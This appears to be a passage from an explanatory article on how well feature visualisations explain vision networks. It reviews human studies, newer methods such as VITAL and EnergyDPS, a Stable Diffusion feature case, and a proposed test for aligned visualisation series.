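Without reference images, participants' accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Synthetic images therefore helped, but photographs helped more, and people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels chosen for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones. The experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants, and used photographs with extreme activations to make the task as easy as possible. Most photographs activate a channel moderately, and those responses are probably harder to predict.

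*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a different task. People see two copies of one photograph, each with a different square covered, and judge which copy excites the unit more. This tests whether they know which part of the picture matters. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that visualisations gave people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives.

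*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026), a large study, found that participants in the older two-choice test could use the weakly exciting reference images to rule out an answer. The study replaced the strongly exciting reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the feature. Participants should then have scored about 50 per cent by guessing, but they chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

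The 82 and 92 per cent figures therefore partly reflect elimination rather than an understanding of the channel. Elimination probably does not explain why photographs did better than synthetic images, because photographs still led by 73 to 65 per cent when the only reference was one strongly exciting image, with no weak ones to help with elimination.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with harder tasks. Participants clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new photograph, or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, each ideally representing one concept. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people to features from six vision transformers. Median click scores ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where 50 is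 chance.

Each participant saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the results don't show how much the synthetic image contributed. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, but they located these features least accurately and agreed least about what they were. This is a reason to distrust one's own sense of understanding a feature.

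### Making visualisations resemble photographs

Several newer methods try to keep the synthetic image closer to what a network normally processes. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

a(x) − λ·‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a is the activation of the chosen feature, h is an early layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When *Feature Accentuation* applied the test by Geirhos and colleagues, using ordinary instead of rank correlation, its images followed a route similar to that of photographs of the class. On average they were even closer to those photographs than the photographs were to each other. With λ = 0, they drifted towards ordinary visualisations.

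The penalty directly rewards similar activations in one layer, so part of this success follows from the method's design. The method can also add a feature that wasn't there. Strengthening "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana added bus-like details, although the iguana had suppressed that class. The paper therefore recommends combining the image with a map of which areas of the original photograph mattered.

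*VITAL* adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those for a set of real photographs, usually 50, rather than maximising an activation. For each channel, it sorts the activations from all positions and matches them by rank to the sorted activations from the photographs. If the new image gives 5, 1 and 3 at three positions, and the sorted reference values are 0, 2 and 4, the targets for those positions are 4, 0 and 2. This does not copy the layout of the photographs, but it discourages repetition, because a picture full of eyes would have too many high values in an eye-detecting channel.

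For units inside the network, the method multiplies each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Otherwise, grass could appear in the picture for an animal's ear just because the two often occur together in photographs.

*VITAL* compared its class pictures for a ResNet-50 with those from two methods that maximise activation. One represents the image by its spatial frequencies, as Olah and colleagues did. The other, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency at the value typical of photographs. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, had to name the class:

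| Images | Correct class named by CLIP |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% |
| *VITAL* | 66.6% |
| MACO | 12.9% |
| Spatial frequencies | 6.7% |

Participants in a 58-person study rated pictures from aligned feature visualisation higher both for fitting a given class name and for resembling the photographs that most strongly activated an inner unit. Their own descriptions of the class pictures were also closer to the correct class. For inner units, the method's synthetic image activated the unit more strongly than one of the unit's 50 most activating photographs in about 56 per cent of comparisons, compared with 26 per cent for MACO.

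These tests mainly establish that the pictures are recognisable. The method receives photographs of the class, so a recognisable picture may reflect those photographs as much as what the network responds to. For the mushroom class "agaric", for example, the picture contains a whole mushroom without the relevance weights, but shows mainly the cap and its colour with them. The picture of the whole mushroom is easier to recognise, but it includes parts that contributed little to the network's decision.

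The route test would also be less independent here, because the method already matches activations in several layers. In a better test, people would predict the network's response to new photographs, including some that separate a cause from its usual surroundings.

### A distribution instead of one best image

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues object to explaining a feature with the single image that activates it most, because that image can be very unlike the images that normally activate the feature. Choosing the top photographs from a dataset is also a problem, because a small change in the cut-off can change which examples appear.

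They look instead for a whole distribution of images, q. Its average activation must reach a chosen level m, and among all distributions that meet this condition, q must be the closest to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If s(x) is the feature's activation, the solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x))

where a higher target m requires a larger β. An example with three kinds of image and β = 2.3 shows the effect. Each additional unit of activation makes an image about ten times as likely relative to the others:

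| Activation | Share of natural images | Share in q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 32% |
| 1 | 9% | 32% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% |

The average activation rises from 0.11 to about 1.04. A search for the single best image would show only the rarest kind of image, while q also includes images with weaker activations.

Their method, EnergyDPS, approximates this distribution with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, it predicts the finished image and slightly changes the current image to raise the feature's activation in that prediction.

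Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer, which steers an image generator through text prompts. They tested 100 random features from DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, at roughly equal activation levels for each method. Four people and two AI models saw sets of four images, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how clearly the images shared a concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The human raters gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. Descriptions of the EnergyDPS images also varied slightly less.

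The raters judged whether a concept was clear, not whether it was correct, and these features have no known correct labels. The diffusion model also favours natural-looking scenes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this may hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to. These could include the fine texture that makes adversarial examples work.

### A feature that example images did not reveal

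In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, photographs helped people more on average than feature visualisations did, but a set of photographs can have too many things in common, or too few obvious ones, to show what a feature responds to. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, describe such a case in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in one layer of its denoising network, then optimised an image to activate each feature.

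The visualisations of feature 9984 showed delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, across different random seeds and denoising stages. The dataset images that activated the feature had no common object or texture, but they shared a composition along the same diagonal, which is noticeable once one knows to look for it. Strengthening the feature during image generation was less informative, because it produced a fairly uniform grey-beige pattern.

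The visualisation was useful here because it suggested an explanation that researchers could check against other images. But they checked by eye, and the optimised images activated the feature at 7 to 10.6, while its maximum in normal operation is 3 to 4. A stronger test would be to mirror the dataset images left to right, which keeps their objects and textures but reverses the diagonal. If the explanation is right, the activation should fall.

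The method also depended heavily on its settings. Every search that started from random noise ended in noise, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from an image the model had generated with the feature strengthened. For another feature, weak constraints gave a muddy texture that resembled a crowd, while stronger ones gave cables, which also appeared in the dataset images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the settings by eye, so a clear result partly reflects that choice. They examined one layer of one model and did not measure how well people understood the images.

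### Checking an aligned series

Most of these doubts also apply to aligned series, because sharing part of the image between frames does not make the frames resemble photographs. The evidence does not transfer exactly, because Geirhos and colleagues tested class units in the last layer, while the published series uses two channels in a middle layer. Those frames could still fail the same tests, especially as images that a network scores very highly can be meaningless texture, like one of the "golf ball" images in the experiments on loss barriers.

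The theoretical limit also remains for a series of six frames, which gives six maxima instead of one, each for a different weighting of the two channels. Together they indicate how strongly an image can excite both channels at once. Photographs usually excite the channels much less, and the maxima do not determine how the channels respond to photographs.

Alignment removes distracting changes in layout, which is a separate problem from whether the visualisations can be trusted. It may make an incorrect explanation more persuasive, because a smooth transition is easier to describe, and confidence was a poor guide to correctness in the study by Colin and colleagues. A high correlation between the activations of neighbouring frames would not show that the explanation is correct either, since the shared layout automatically raises the correlation.

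A careful user could adapt the route test to the series, which would involve these steps:

1. Collect photographs that strongly excite only the first channel, only the second, or both.
2. In each earlier layer, average every channel over all positions, so that a shared layout does not count as agreement.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between each frame and the matching photographs. Compare the first frame with the first group, the last frame with the second, and the middle frame with the photographs that excite both.
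4. Rescale the results so that 1 is the agreement within a group of photographs and 0 is the agreement with random photographs.

If the middle frame scores near 0, or no photographs excite both channels, the series is not good evidence that the network combines the two patterns in ordinary images. Starting every frame from the same photograph, with the penalty from *Feature Accentuation*, might give better scores and would keep the layout steady.

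Even a high score would not rule out the cow-and-grass problem, so the user should also test a prediction. If a swirl turns into an eye as the weight moves to the second channel, covering the eyes in new photographs should lower that channel's activation more than covering an equal area elsewhere. The photographs should include moderate activations as well as extreme ones. Someone else could make predictions using only the photographs that activate the channel most, and the difference in accuracy between the two sets of predictions would measure how much the aligned series adds.
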